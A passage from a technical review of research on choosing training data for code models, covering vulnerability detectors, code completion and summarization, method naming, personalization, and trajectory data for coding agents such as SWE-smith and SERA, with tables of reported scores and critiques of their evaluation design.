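Chakraborty and colleagues tried a simpler remedy on Real-Vul. To make detectors depend less on particular tokens, they inserted dead code, which doesn't change what the program does, into copies of vulnerable functions and added them to the training data. LineVul's F1 rose from 20 to 46, and its precision from 11% to 37%, but the graph-based detectors improved much less. All the test functions came from projects in the training data, so the result doesn't show that dead code helps with new projects.

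### Larger language models

Most of the detectors in these experiments have fewer than 250 million parameters, and there is little evidence on larger models. Chakraborty and colleagues also fine-tuned CodeLlama and Mixtral, which they describe as 7-billion-parameter models, on Real-Vul with the added dead code. CodeLlama had an F1 of 42 and Mixtral 46, no better than LineVul. However, the accuracy, precision and recall published for the two larger models can all be correct only if about one in eight of their test functions was vulnerable. In the full Real-Vul test set, about one in 800 functions is vulnerable, so the comparison with LineVul is probably unfair, and the larger models might have done worse than LineVul on the full set.

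Because these tests also used familiar projects and both models are now old, they don't show how much worse a language model from 2025 or 2026 performs on a new project. Such a model may depend less on names than LineVul does, because it can follow a value through several files, while LineVul processes one function at a time. Its pretraining data probably also includes many public security fixes. A fair test would need vulnerabilities found after the model's training ended, in projects absent from its training data, and as many harmless functions as a real codebase contains.

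## Choosing training data for code completion and summarization

A company may know of only five vulnerabilities in its code, but it can train a completion model on every line its programmers have written, and a summarization model on every commented function. So for these tasks, a team can choose between project-specific data, cross-project data and both. Most experiments on this choice date from 2017 to 2022. Their models are tiny by the standards of 2026, so their scores are out of date. But the researchers could control what most of the models had trained on, which is rarely possible with a current commercial model.

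### Counting words at several levels

The early cache models kept two sets of word counts, one from a large body of code and one from the code near the cursor. Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017), in *Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?*, extended this to every level of a project. Their nested cache model keeps separate counts for other projects, for each directory from the top of the project down to the open file, and for the open file itself. It predicts a token as follows:

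1. At each level, it looks up what followed the same preceding tokens. Levels where that phrase never occurred drop out.
2. It starts with the most general level and averages its probabilities equally with those of the next level down, until it reaches the open file.
3. It does the same for shorter phrases and averages the results, giving the longest phrase the most weight.

Suppose 90% of the accounting company's calls to `open_ledger` outside the billing directory pass `tenant_id`, and 10% pass `archive_id`. In the other billing files, the two are equally common. In the open file, both calls so far pass `archive_id`. Other projects never call this function, so they contribute no counts. For the full phrase, the probability of `archive_id` starts at 0.1. Averaging in the other billing files raises it to (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3, and averaging in the open file raises it to (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65.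 The two calls in the open file are therefore enough to make `archive_id` the more likely argument, even though `tenant_id` is more common in the rest of the company's code.

Hellendoorn and Devanbu trained their models on 107 Java projects and tested them on 38 others. In one test, a model could add each file of the test project to its counts after predicting that file. In the other, the model had access to all of the project's files except the one it was predicting. The table gives cross-entropy in bits per token, so lower values are better.

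| How the model stores its counts | Earlier files of the project | All other files of the project |
|---|---|---|
| One pool for all code | 5.54 | 5.30 |
| One pool, plus a cache for the open file | 3.43 | 3.32 |
| Separate counts for each directory | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Separate counts, plus a cache for the open file | 2.57 | 2.23 |

*Big Code != Big Vocabulary* used the same program and data, and reports that the single-pool model needs 6.25 bits when it has no files from the test project. Adding the project's files to the pool lowers that figure by less than a bit, because the counts from 107 other projects are much larger. Keeping the project's files separate lowers it by about two more bits. How a model combines the two kinds of data can therefore matter more than whether it has both.

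The last column is somewhat optimistic as a forecast for new code, because some of the "other files" are newer than the file under test and can contain names that it introduced.

More cross-project data hardly helped the nested cache model. When Hellendoorn and Devanbu trained it on about a hundred times as many projects, its cross-entropy fell by 0.06 bits and its mean reciprocal rank rose by 0.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over all tokens, of 1 divided by the position of the correct token in the model's list of suggestions.

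### When more projects help

That result could mean that the extra projects contained little new information, or that counting was a poor way to extract it. The experiments in *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* favor the second explanation. Neural networks of the time could only predict names from a fixed vocabulary, which excluded names like `open_ledger`. The researchers trained a network to build names from common pieces, such as `open` and `led`, which let it produce any name and train on far more projects.

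They also adapted the network to each test project. After the network predicted a stretch of code, they updated its weights once on that stretch before moving on to the next. The network was therefore always tested on code before training on it. They restored the original weights before starting each new project. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of their larger network on the same 38 Java projects.

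| Training projects | Without adaptation | With adaptation | Gain from project-specific data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 64.3 | 77.3 | 13.0 |
| 13,362 | 75.8 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Transfer gain | 11.5 | 5.1 | |

Code from other projects and code from the test project are each less useful when the other is available, but each still helps. A network trained on 107 other projects and the test project's earlier files did slightly better than one trained on 13,362 other projects and nothing from the test project.

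The transfer gain also depends on the model. A network with a quarter as many features gained 7.1 points without adaptation and 2.9 with it, while the nested cache model gained only half a point. In Python, the larger network gained 4.5 points without adaptation and 0.9 with it.

Some of the gain may come from copied code, since a collection of 13,362 projects is more likely to include near-duplicates of the test files. The researchers did not fully examine the effect of duplication, but they saw signs of considerable copying in their C collection. C also had the largest transfer gain without adaptation of the three languages, at 15.7 points.

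### A few hundred comments against 165,000

By 2022, researchers were starting from pretrained models and asking which examples to fine-tune them on. Ahmed and Devanbu studied this choice for summarizing functions in 18 Java and 16 Python projects. They held out the newest fifth of each project's functions for validation and testing.

The researchers dated each function using `git blame`, which shows when each line last changed, and took the earliest date among the function's lines. In one example, a programmer had rewritten the first line in January 2018, but the other lines dated from August 2015, so the function counts as code from 2015. The date is wrong if programmers have since changed every line, or if they uploaded the code long after writing it. The researchers never split functions with the same date between the training data and the later data.

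Ahmed and Devanbu compared four models:

- GraphCodeBERT had learned to read code in pretraining, but not to write text.
- GCBhybrid is GraphCodeBERT with a writing component, which they had trained to repair scrambled comments.
- CodeT5 had learned both to read and to write, mostly by filling gaps in code.
- PolyGlot is GraphCodeBERT after fine-tuning on more than 900,000 functions with comments, in several programming languages.

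The first three models were fine-tuned either on cross-project data (about 165,000 examples for Java and 252,000 for Python) or on the test project alone. PolyGlot had already been trained on cross-project data, so further training on the test project gave it both kinds. In each cell of the table, the BLEU score before the slash is for cross-project data, and the score after it is for project-specific data alone or, in PolyGlot's case, both kinds together.

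| Test projects, by number of training functions | GraphCodeBERT | GCBhybrid | CodeT5 | PolyGlot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Java projects, over 150 | 18.7 / 12.8 | 18.8 / 22.7 | 19.5 / 22.7 | 19.7 / 25.9 |
| 7 Python projects, over 150 | 17.5 / 14.3 | 17.3 / 20.3 | 18.6 / 22.3 | 17.3 / 24.3 |
| 6 Java projects, 100 to 150 | 17.7 / 11.6 | 17.8 / 21.3 | 19.2 / 5.3 | 18.9 / 23.4 |
| 7 Python projects, 100 to 150 | 15.3 / 13.9 | 19.0 / 21.4 | 17.9 / 10.7 | 19.3 / 26.9 |
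| 4 projects in either language, under 100 | 15.4 / 8.9 | 15.7 / 15.0 | 17.2 / 2.8 | 17.3 / 19.2 |

For projects with more than 150 training functions, CodeT5 summarized code better when trained on those functions than on hundreds of thousands from other projects. With fewer, it mostly failed, probably because it had too few examples, whatever their source. When trained on random Java examples from other projects, it also scored only 2.3 BLEU with 100 examples, but 18.6 with 200 and 20.3 with all 165,000. It seems to need about 150 examples, from any project, to learn what a summary looks like.

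PolyGlot trained on both cross-project and same-project data had the highest average in every group. It shares its base model with GraphCodeBERT, so comparing the two measures the gain from transfer. When both models had also trained on the test project, the cross-project examples added 10 to 13 points. Much of this gain probably comes from learning to write comments at all, since GCBhybrid, which could already write them, scored 2 to 5.5 points below PolyGlot after training on the test project alone.

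The gains also varied widely between projects. Across all 34, project-specific data raised PolyGlot's score by 5.8 points on average, but the median gain was only 2.4. Three projects account for almost half of the total gain. Among them, the Python project `grimoirelab-perceval` went from 11.1 to 50.3, and the Java project TieFaces went from 39.0 to 72.1. These three had between 15 and 24 test functions each, and scores this high suggest that their comments follow a formula that the model could copy. The score fell on seven projects, by less than 2 points each. A team can therefore expect a modest gain, with a small chance of a very large one.

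Even for the largest Java project, with 1,341 training functions, the training took only 2.4% as much computation as cross-project fine-tuning. However, the median Java project needed 335 days to collect 100 examples, and the median Python project needed 496 days.

### Naming methods that did not exist yet

In one respect, the dates in the next experiment are more careful. Bogomolov, Zhuravlev and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Project-Level Fine-Tuning of ML4SE Models*, tested models that suggest a name for a Java method. They prepared each project as follows:

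1. They traced every method through the project's history, using a tool that recognizes when a programmer has renamed or moved one.
2. They found the commit by which 80% of the methods existed, and used the project's code at that commit for training.
3. They divided the methods created afterwards by date, using the earlier half for validation and the later half for testing.
4. They removed validation and test methods that duplicated a training method.

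The first step keeps lightly edited old methods from counting as new, as they could in the experiment of Nie and colleagues.

Bogomolov and colleagues tested CodeTransformer, a 108-million-parameter model pretrained on more than 15 million methods, and two much smaller models, Code2Seq and TreeLSTM. They compared three versions of each model: one trained on other projects, one trained from scratch on the test project, and one trained on other projects and then fine-tuned on the test project. Of 100 projects, 47 had at least 20 test methods. The table shows average F1 for the parts of each name.

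| Model | Projects | Other projects only | Test project only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTransformer | 26 large | 40.9 | 42.9 | 47.6 |
| CodeTransformer | 21 small | 38.6 | 43.1 | 57.7 |
| Code2Seq | 26 large | 34.5 | 30.8 | 40.2 |
| Code2Seq | 21 small | 37.4 | 24.2 | 44.1 |
| TreeLSTM | 26 large | 26.6 | 15.4 | 29.2 |
| TreeLSTM | 21 small | 31.6 | 12.5 | 34.2 |

Large projects here are those with at least 100 test methods. Using both kinds of data together gave the best average in every row. Fine-tuning on the project made CodeTransformer significantly better on 34 of the 47 projects and worse on two. For Code2Seq, the numbers were 26 and one, and for TreeLSTM, 18 and six. CodeTransformer, the largest model, improved on the most projects, so project-specific data still helped after heavy pretraining.

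CodeTransformer did about as well when trained from scratch on one project as when trained on millions of methods from other projects. The single-project version was significantly better on 13 projects, significantly worse on 18 and not significantly different on 16. Compared with a version trained on both kinds of data, it was significantly worse on 43 projects, and the test found no significant difference on the other four. CodeTransformer's transfer gain was 4.7 points on large projects and 14.6 on small ones. As in completion, other projects' data helped most where there was probably little local data.

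The new predictions give some idea of what the models learned. In about a third of the cases where fine-tuning improved CodeTransformer's suggestion, the correct name already belonged to another method in the training data. In the project `gocd`, test names start with "should", while the model had learned from other projects to start them with "test". After fine-tuning, about 60% of its improved names in `gocd` were test names that began with "should", a convention that is useful only to people working on that project.

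New methods were also harder to name than old ones. Without project-specific training, CodeTransformer scored 48.5 on code from the training snapshots and 40.9 on later methods, and the smaller models lost about 12 points. The older code may have been easier, or more of it may have had copies in the cross-project training data. Either way, a cross-project test on old code would have overstated how well all three models did on newly written code.

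### Tuning a model to a project, a company or a person

A separate copy of a model for every project takes a lot of storage. Zlotchevski, Clement and colleagues tested whether training only part of a model would be enough (*Exploring and Evaluating Personalized Models for Code Generation*, 2022). Their model writes unit tests, short programs that check whether a method works. They tuned it separately to each of 20 Java projects, using 651 to 2,842 examples per project.

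| What the project's data changes | Parameters trained | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 16.1 |
| The whole model | 406 million | 38.4 |
| The layers that represent and output tokens | 53 million | 36.9 |
| The last block of layers | 17 million | 37.8 |
| An added prefix, with the model itself unchanged | 10 million | 37.7 |

The differences between the four tuning methods were not statistically significant. With the prefix, one copy of the model can serve many projects at once, because each request only needs its own project's prefix. However, training the prefix took the most computation, and training the whole model took the least to reach a given quality.

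The jump from 16.1 to about 38 probably overstates what a team would gain. Zlotchevski and colleagues divided each project's examples into four parts and tested on each part in turn, without regard to dates, and tests in the same project often share set-up code. The practical benefit is also smaller by stricter measures. The share of first suggestions identical to the programmer's test rose from under 1% to between 4% and 6%.

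There was also no control for the extra examples that a tuned model has seen. *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2025) added that control in a study of completion for 136 developers at Apache and Spring, two organizations that maintain open-source Java software. Each developer's latest 500 completions formed the test set, and the training data came only from earlier changes.

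They first trained two sizes of a model called T5 on about 2,000 projects, leaving out all code from the organization under test. They then continued training on either the developer's own earlier code or the earlier code of all the studied developers at the organization. For 20 developers, they also ran two controls on the small T5:

- To compare the developer's code with colleagues' code fairly, they cut the organization's data to the same number of examples as the developer's.
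- To check whether the organization's data helped only because there was more of it, they trained another model on equally many new examples from unrelated projects.

From these controls, they concluded that the gains came from how specific the data was, not only from its quantity.

The organization's data worked better than the developer's because there was much more of it. Training on the organization's data significantly improved the small T5 for 64% of the 136 developers and made it worse for one. Among the 50 Apache developers with the least code of their own, the median gain in exactly correct completions was 1.1 percentage points from the developer's data and 3.6 from the organization's. Three of these 50 gained 39 points or more from the organization's data, which suggests that their new code closely followed a pattern in older code.

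The "organization" data includes both colleagues' work on the developer's own projects and code from the organization's other projects, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. A company can still use the result, because it can train one model on all the code it owns instead of one for each programmer.

The organization's data also improved Code Llama, a model with 7 billion parameters, for 11 of 20 developers, although its pretraining data very likely included both organizations' public code. This is weaker evidence for personalization than the T5 results because Code Llama, unlike the T5 models, had not already been trained to complete short gaps in unrelated code. Some of its gain may therefore come from learning how long a completion should be, which it could have learned just as well from unrelated examples.

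The small T5 trained on the organization's code performed about as well as a T5 12.5 times its size without that training. The smaller model costs less to run per completion, so after enough completions the savings cover the cost of training. Giagnorio and colleagues used the two T5 models because they knew neither had previously been trained on the organization's code. A company choosing between current models would have to repeat the calculation, since the large model it could rent today is far better than the larger T5, a 2019 design with 750 million parameters.

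### Training on the project or showing the model its files

In all four experiments, on summaries, method names, unit tests and personalized completion, the model was given little more than a single method. A team whose completion tool can add other files to the request would therefore probably gain less from training. For example, including one existing test from `gocd` would be enough to show a capable model that test names start with "should".

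The older completion experiments allow a rough comparison between the nested cache model, which looks up the project's files without retraining, and the adapted network, which updates its weights by training on them. *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* tested both on the same Java projects. It also tested the adapted network with a small cache, which retrieves names that followed the same five tokens earlier. The table shows mean reciprocal rank.

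| Method | All tokens, 107 training projects | Identifiers, 107 training projects | All tokens, 13,362 training projects | Identifiers, 13,362 training projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the project's files | 74.6 | 56.8 | 75.0 | 59.1 |
| Adapting the weights | 77.3 | 55.4 | 82.4 | 62.9 |
| Adapting the weights, with a cache | 78.3 | 58.3 | 83.3 | 65.5 |

Lookup was better for identifiers, the hardest part of completion, when there were few training projects, but the adapted network was better at everything when there were many. The network was also a stronger model than the cache's word counts, so the comparison reflects the kind of model as much as where it keeps project knowledge. The last row is better evidence because only the cache changes. The cache added 2.6 to 2.9 points on identifiers even though the network had already trained on the project's earlier files, so weights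 and lookup supplied partly different information.

The case for lookup has become stronger since then. A cache can only repeat a name that has already followed the same few tokens, but a current language model can read the definition of `open_ledger` and work out a correct call that nobody in the company has written before. It also has the new definition as soon as a tool fetches the changed file, while a model trained last month still has the old argument order in its weights. But van Dam found that large models already learn a lot from the open file, so the remaining gain from either method may be modest.

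How well lookup works depends on finding the right files. Hellendoorn and Devanbu's results suggest starting with the open file's directory and its neighbors. With all the project's other files available, separate counts for each directory predicted code better than a cache of the open file did (2.94 bits against 3.32, where lower is better).

Fine-tuning is more promising for habits spread so thinly over a large codebase that a few files wouldn't show them. It also suits a company that has at least a few hundred examples and wants to run a small model on its own machines, where long prompts are slow. With fewer than about 100 examples, Ahmed and Devanbu's models often did worse after training on the project alone, while a single relevant file in the prompt can help from the start.

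It therefore makes sense for most teams to start by including project files in the request. Fine-tuning on the whole organization's older code makes sense only if a test on newer code shows a further gain with those files still included. The fine-tuning should start from a model already trained on a broad range of projects, since CodeTransformer did better on nearly every project when trained on both other projects' code and the project's own than on the project's own code alone.

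## Choosing training data for coding agents

A coding agent finds the files it needs on its own, so its training data has to show how to search a project, edit its code and run its tests. Most of this data consists of trajectories, which are records of earlier runs.

### How an agent learns from trajectories

In the most common method, a strong model (the teacher) attempts many tasks while a program records each step. A smaller model (the student) then trains to reproduce the recorded steps. Someone first has to supply the tasks, and Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, made theirs by planting bugs in working software:

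1. An agent installs a repository, and a person checks that its tests run.
2. A program or a language model plants a bug, for example by removing a condition or rewriting a function.
3. If a test that used to pass now fails, the bug becomes a task, and a language model writes a bug report for it.
4. The teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tries to fix the bug.
5. The student trains on the trajectories that made the tests pass.

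SWE-smith contains 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories, none of them among the twelve in SWE-bench. After training on 5,016 trajectories, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B resolved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, up from about 7%. Some teams instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the tasks itself and receives a reward whenever its change passes the tests.

Much of what a model learns from a trajectory applies to any project. *Hybrid-Gym* sorted the actions in successful SWE-bench trajectories by purpose. About 49% were for exploring the repository and 28% for checking the solution, while only 13% were for writing it. Most of the exploration used a few standard commands, such as `grep`, which searches files for a piece of text. But a trajectory also contains facts that apply to only one project, such as which directory the accounting company uses for its ledger tests. A team therefore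 has to decide how many repositories to take trajectories from, and whether to include the one where the agent will work.

### More repositories, the same number of trajectories

Four experiments kept the number of trajectories fixed and varied the number of repositories they came from. Yang and colleagues used their planted bugs. In *CLI-Gym* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent breaks a working system, for instance by corrupting a file that the data library pandas needs, and another agent has to repair it. In *Hybrid-Gym*, agents had to find the function that fits a description and write documentation for it. *POSEIDON* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned scientific software into tasks such as reproducing an analysis or correcting an error in one.

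| Experiment | Trajectories | Source repositories | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 700 | 4, 25, 50 or 100 | 500 in SWE-bench Verified |
| Lin and colleagues | 100 | Various numbers from a pool of 29 | 80 or 89 in Terminal-Bench, depending on the version |
| *Hybrid-Gym* | 500 | 7 or 500 | 50 easier ones from SWE-bench |
| *POSEIDON* | Fixed | 20% to 100% of the collection | 761 in four scientific benchmarks |

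In all four, training on more repositories produced a better agent. Yang and colleagues found that the score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories, so going from 4 to 8 helped about as much as going from 50 to 100.

The agreement between the experiments is more convincing than any one of them. Yang and colleagues tested a small 7-billion-parameter model, and a similar model trained on several hundred trajectories of the same kind resolved only 8.6% of the tasks. The scores Yang and colleagues compared are probably within a few points of each other, and each has a standard error of more than 1 point. Terminal-Bench has so few tasks that a score of 35% has a standard error of about 5 points. In *Hybrid-Gym*, the seven repositories were also unusually large, so the two training sets differed in both the number and size of their projects.

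*POSEIDON* has the best controls. It also fixed the average difficulty and the mix of task types, and it excluded repositories that matched the benchmarks' own. Scores rose with repository coverage on all four benchmarks, though not at every step. With a fifth of the repositories, the trained model matched or scored below the untrained one on two benchmarks. If that means a fifth of the full collection of 7,110, the smallest set had about 1,400 repositories. Drawing on more repositories can apparently still help far beyond the 100 where Yang and colleagues stopped, at least for scientific work.

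There are two plausible reasons why breadth helps. An agent trained on only four projects may learn habits that suit only those four, such as always running the tests with the same command. A larger pool is also more likely to include a project that resembles the test project. If breadth works mainly through resemblance, twenty well-chosen finance repositories could help the accounting company more than two hundred random ones. None of the four experiments separates these explanations.

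### Larger collections change several things at once

Very large collections usually have more tasks and trajectories as well as more repositories, so results from them don't show how much the additional repositories help. For example, a high score after training on all of Scale-SWE, a 2026 collection built by automatically harvesting pull requests, may come from the range of repositories, the number of examples or the kind of task.

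In *From Repositories to Training Environments*, each repository becomes one environment, in which an agent has to rebuild the whole project from a written description. The number of repositories and the amount of data therefore grow together. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on up to 5,577 of these environments and tested it on NL2Repo-Bench, which uses the same kind of task. The model's score rose from 23.8% to 36.5% with the first 3,000 environments and to 46.4% with the rest, a gain of about 4 points per thousand environments in both stages. The experiment can't separate the effect of new repositories from that of more trajectories, because the researchers didn't also collect more trajectories from the first 3,000 environments.

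Lin and colleagues trained a model on increasing shares of 291 trajectories from their 29 repositories, and the improvement leveled off after about 200 trajectories. That fits the idea that an agent needs new projects as well as more practice on old ones, but their test set is small, so it is hard to tell where the curve flattens.

The kind of task can matter more than breadth. *Hybrid-Gym* lists results for the same base model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, after training on each of five collections: SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith, SWE-Play and its own. The last column shows how often the model wrote tests that expose a reported bug.

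| Training data | Trajectories | Repositories | SWE-bench Verified | SWT-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 11 | 20.6% | 2.8% |
| R2E-Gym | 3,321 | 10 | 34.4% | 4.4% |
| SWE-smith | 5,016 | 128 | 40.2% | 10.6% |
| SWE-Play | 704 | 28 | 31.2% | 16.2% |
| Hybrid-Gym | 4,470 | 762 | 32.4% | 16.9% |

A model trained on R2E-Gym, which consists of issue-fixing tasks from 10 repositories, fixed more issues than one trained on Hybrid-Gym, which covers 762 repositories but has no issue-fixing tasks. The Hybrid-Gym model did better at writing tests, where training on R2E-Gym halved the base model's score. The collections also differ in their teachers and harnesses, so the table can't show how much each factor contributes. It does show that an agent's training can transfer to new repositories without transferring to a new kind of work in them.

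A gain from longer trajectories can also be mistaken for a gain from broader ones. In another *Hybrid-Gym* experiment, an agent trained on the longest quarter of a pool of trajectories did much better than one trained on the same number of trajectories from the shortest quarter. Difficulty seems to matter less. Yang and colleagues trained on four sets of 500 trajectories of increasing difficulty and got resolve rates of 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%. *POSEIDON* also found no consistent trend with difficulty.

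Finally, collections differ in how accurate their tests are. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, examined 2,001 tasks from SWE-Gym and found that 55% had a test that would reject some correct fix. They then used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 original tasks, and again on 512 checked tasks of matching difficulty. The checked tasks raised the score by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro, neither of which shares a repository with the training tasks. If one set of repositories has better tests than another, a difference of this size could be mistaken for an effect of breadth.

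### SERA: training an agent on one repository

The accounting company can't plant bugs the way Yang and colleagues did unless its tests are good enough to detect them. Shen and colleagues designed *SERA* for this situation. Their method needs no tests:

1. The teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, receives a randomly chosen function and a vague instruction that there is a certain type of problem near it. There are 51 types, including some that concern only the clarity of the code. The teacher makes a change.
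2. The teacher describes the change in the form of a pull request.
3. In a fresh run, the teacher receives only this description and tries to make the same change again.
4. A program calculates what share of the lines in the original change also appear in the new one.

The student can train on both runs, because even an unsuccessful run shows how to search a repository and turn an instruction into an edit. In tests with general data, Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between training on closely matching runs and training on runs selected without a matching requirement. This is consistent with the finding about faulty tests in SWE-Gym, because in reinforcement learning a wrong reward directly affects what the model learns.

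To imitate specialization on a private project, the researchers generated between 46,000 and 54,000 trajectories for each of Django, SymPy and Sphinx, the three largest repositories in SWE-bench Verified. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen 3-32B for each repository on 8,000 of its trajectories. Of each 8,000, 5,000 came from open-ended first runs and 3,000 from second runs that reproduced at least half of the original lines.

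The table compares these specialists with their teacher and with a copy of Qwen 3-32B trained on 10,000 trajectories from other repositories. The column labels 32K and 64K give the maximum amount of text, in thousands of tokens, that a model could hold during a task. Each score is the average of three runs.

| Test tasks | General data, 32K | Specialist, 32K | Teacher, 32K | Specialist, 64K | Teacher, 64K |
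|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django (231) | 45.60% | 52.23% | 51.20% | 56.56% | 58.58% |
| SymPy (75) | 48.89% | 51.11% | 48.89% | 48.00% | 56.00% |
| Sphinx (44) | not given | 37.14% | 43.51% | 35.61% | 48.87% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the specialists match or exceed their teacher on Django and SymPy, but have low confidence in the comparison. The specialists solved about two more tasks than the teacher in each of those repositories. On Sphinx, the specialist solved about three fewer.

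The 32K limit also favors the specialists, which were trained at that length, while the teacher can use more text. With 64K, the teacher beat the specialists on all three repositories, by 2, 8 and 13 points. Devstral-Small-2, a smaller general-purpose model, beat them by 6, 8 and 18 points. A company that has enough memory for 64K might therefore do better with a good general model than with this kind of specialist, though training the specialists on longer trajectories might narrow the gap.

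For choosing training data, comparing the specialist with a model trained on general data is more useful than comparing it with the teacher. On Django, the specialist led the general model by 6.6 points, and the general model scored below the teacher even when trained on 16,000 trajectories, twice as many as the specialist had. But on SymPy, the general model matched the teacher, and the specialist led by only 2.2 points.

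These leads are also slightly too large, because Shen and colleagues tried three filters on each repository's data and the table shows only the best score. On Django, the specialist beat the general model under every filter, by at least 4.3 points. On SymPy, it scored below the general model under the other two filters, at 46.67% and 44.89%. A company has to choose its filter before it knows the results on future tasks, so the SymPy result is not good evidence for specialization.

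### Mixing Django data with general data

Shen and colleagues also varied the share of Django trajectories in the training set. They trained three models on each set, with 100%, 75%, 25% or no Django data. At 1,500 trajectories, the share made a significant difference (p = 0.003). Models trained only on Django data beat those trained only on general data (p = 0.009), as did models trained on 75% Django data (p = 0.005).

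The test supports including Django data, but it doesn't support leaving out data from other repositories. Shen and colleagues report no significant difference between mixtures with 75% and 100% Django data. Because the total amount of training data was fixed, the experiment doesn't show whether adding general trajectories to a full Django set would help. The p-values apply only to Django's tasks.

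One specialist model for two repositories might be cheaper to run than two specialists. Shen and colleagues trained a model on 4,000 trajectories from Django and 4,000 from SymPy, and it scored 50.07% on Django and 46.22% on SymPy. They point out that its average of 48.15% beats the general model's 47.25%. The whole advantage comes from Django, though, since the combined specialist scored 2.7 points lower than the general model on SymPy.

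### Later snapshots may contain the fixes

SWE-bench tasks come from different years, and each one starts from the code as it was just before the fix. Shen and colleagues wanted training data that covered the same years. For each repository, they found the earliest and latest commits among the test tasks and generated trajectories from five evenly spaced snapshots in that period.

A snapshot taken after a bug fix contains the corrected function, as with the time-zone bug in `ledger-core`. If the teacher opens that function while working on the snapshot, the corrected lines become part of a trajectory. A student trained on that trajectory could then be tested on the old bug. In *SERA*, the last snapshot of a repository should contain the fixes for nearly all of its test issues.

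Shen and colleagues state that their training tasks contain no information about the test issues or their solutions. They created the tasks without using those issues, except that they showed the teacher a SWE-bench description as an example of the format. But the code around the tasks could still include the fixes for the test issues.

This is a limit of the design, and nobody has shown that it raised the scores. The student is trained on a corrected function only if one of its 8,000 trajectories shows it. Qwen 3-32B's pretraining data probably included these public fixes, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, so training on them again may have added little. But any benefit would go only to the specialists, because the general data excludes the SWE-bench repositories. Training on the earliest snapshot alone would settle whether the fixes raised the scores. It would also match what a company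 can do, since its own training data always predates the bugs it hasn't fixed yet.

### A SymPy specialist with cleaner dates

Yang and colleagues took this precaution in an experiment on SymPy. They planted bugs in a snapshot from just before January 2022, collected 700 trajectories, and tested only on the 22 SymPy tasks in SWE-bench Verified created after that date.

| Student | Training data | Later SymPy tasks resolved |
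|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 700 trajectories from 100 other repositories | 13.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 700 trajectories from SymPy | 21.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 5,016 general trajectories | 33.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | The same, then 700 from SymPy | 42.4% |

With the smaller model, both training sets were the same size, so the difference comes from their contents. The larger model's specialist was trained on both kinds of data, as most companies would do, but it also had more data in total. The improvement is about two additional tasks in each case, though Yang and colleagues call it significant. With 22 tasks, a score of 33% has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The experiment avoids the dating problem, but it is too small to show how much specialization helps.

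They also tested the specialists on the rest of the benchmark and describe the loss there as slight. Such a loss is unimportant for a company with one large codebase, but it matters if the same agent also has to work on client projects.

### Why the benchmark's own repositories did not help in Hybrid-Gym

*Hybrid-Gym* reports a different result. It compares training on 500 function-finding trajectories from the twelve SWE-bench repositories with training on 500 from other repositories. Using the benchmark's own repositories brought no advantage, and the paper suggests that general skills matter more than memorizing facts about a repository.

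The amount of data per repository probably explains much of this. If 500 trajectories are spread evenly over twelve repositories, each repository gets about 42. Training on 42 short searches in Django gives an agent little information about most of the codebase. The SymPy specialist trained on 700 trajectories from one repository, and the Django specialist trained on 8,000.

The comparison with the most diverse set also changes both familiarity and breadth. The benchmark's repositories are familiar, but there are only twelve of them, against 500 in the diverse set, so the loss of breadth could cancel any benefit from familiarity. A comparison with twelve other repositories of similar size would isolate the effect of familiarity.

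The training task may also have contributed. Finding and documenting a function should teach an agent where things are, but it doesn't require the agent to change how the code behaves. The *SERA* tasks and fixing Yang and colleagues' planted bugs both require such changes.

The base model matters because a weaker model has more basic skills to learn. Before training, Qwen 2.5 Coder resolved only 1.8% of SWE-bench Verified in its 7B version and 7.0% in its 32B version, and it often failed to edit files at all. Qwen 3-32B started at 24.4%. For a model that can't yet edit files reliably, general practice may help more than knowledge of Django. The smaller SymPy specialist, which also started from Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, may be a counterexample, but its gain of two tasks is weak evidence.

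Finally, the test could easily have missed a real benefit. It had 50 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, roughly the size of the Django specialist's lead over the general model. *Hybrid-Gym* also used tasks that DeepSeek-V3 could solve, which may require less knowledge of the project than the harder tasks where a specialist would help most. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit from a few dozen trajectories per repository, but it doesn't contradict the Django result.

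### Stronger base models

By late 2026, researchers were training models whose starting scores were well above the specialists' final scores. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model trained in *From Repositories to Training Environments*, resolved 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified before the additional training.

Training a model to rebuild whole repositories also improved its performance on other projects. It gained 6.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, 5.2 on SWE-bench Pro and 6.8 on Terminal-Bench, although none of the training tasks involved fixing an issue. The researchers excluded repositories that appear in established benchmarks, so the gains on SWE-bench are unlikely to come from familiarity with its projects. The model gained only 1.3 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers languages other than Python, perhaps because the training projects were in Python.

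*POSEIDON* used the same base model, so the benefit of breadth isn't limited to weak student models. Neither experiment trained on its test repositories, so neither measured the effect of specialization. A stronger model might gain less from specialization than Qwen 3-32B did, because it can find and read the relevant files more reliably. The agent in *From Repositories to Training Environments* could also hold about 262,000 tokens in context, eight times as many as the *SERA* specialists in their main test. For an agent with these advantages, specialization might do more to reduce reading time than to raise the resolve rate.

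### Notes about the repository instead of training

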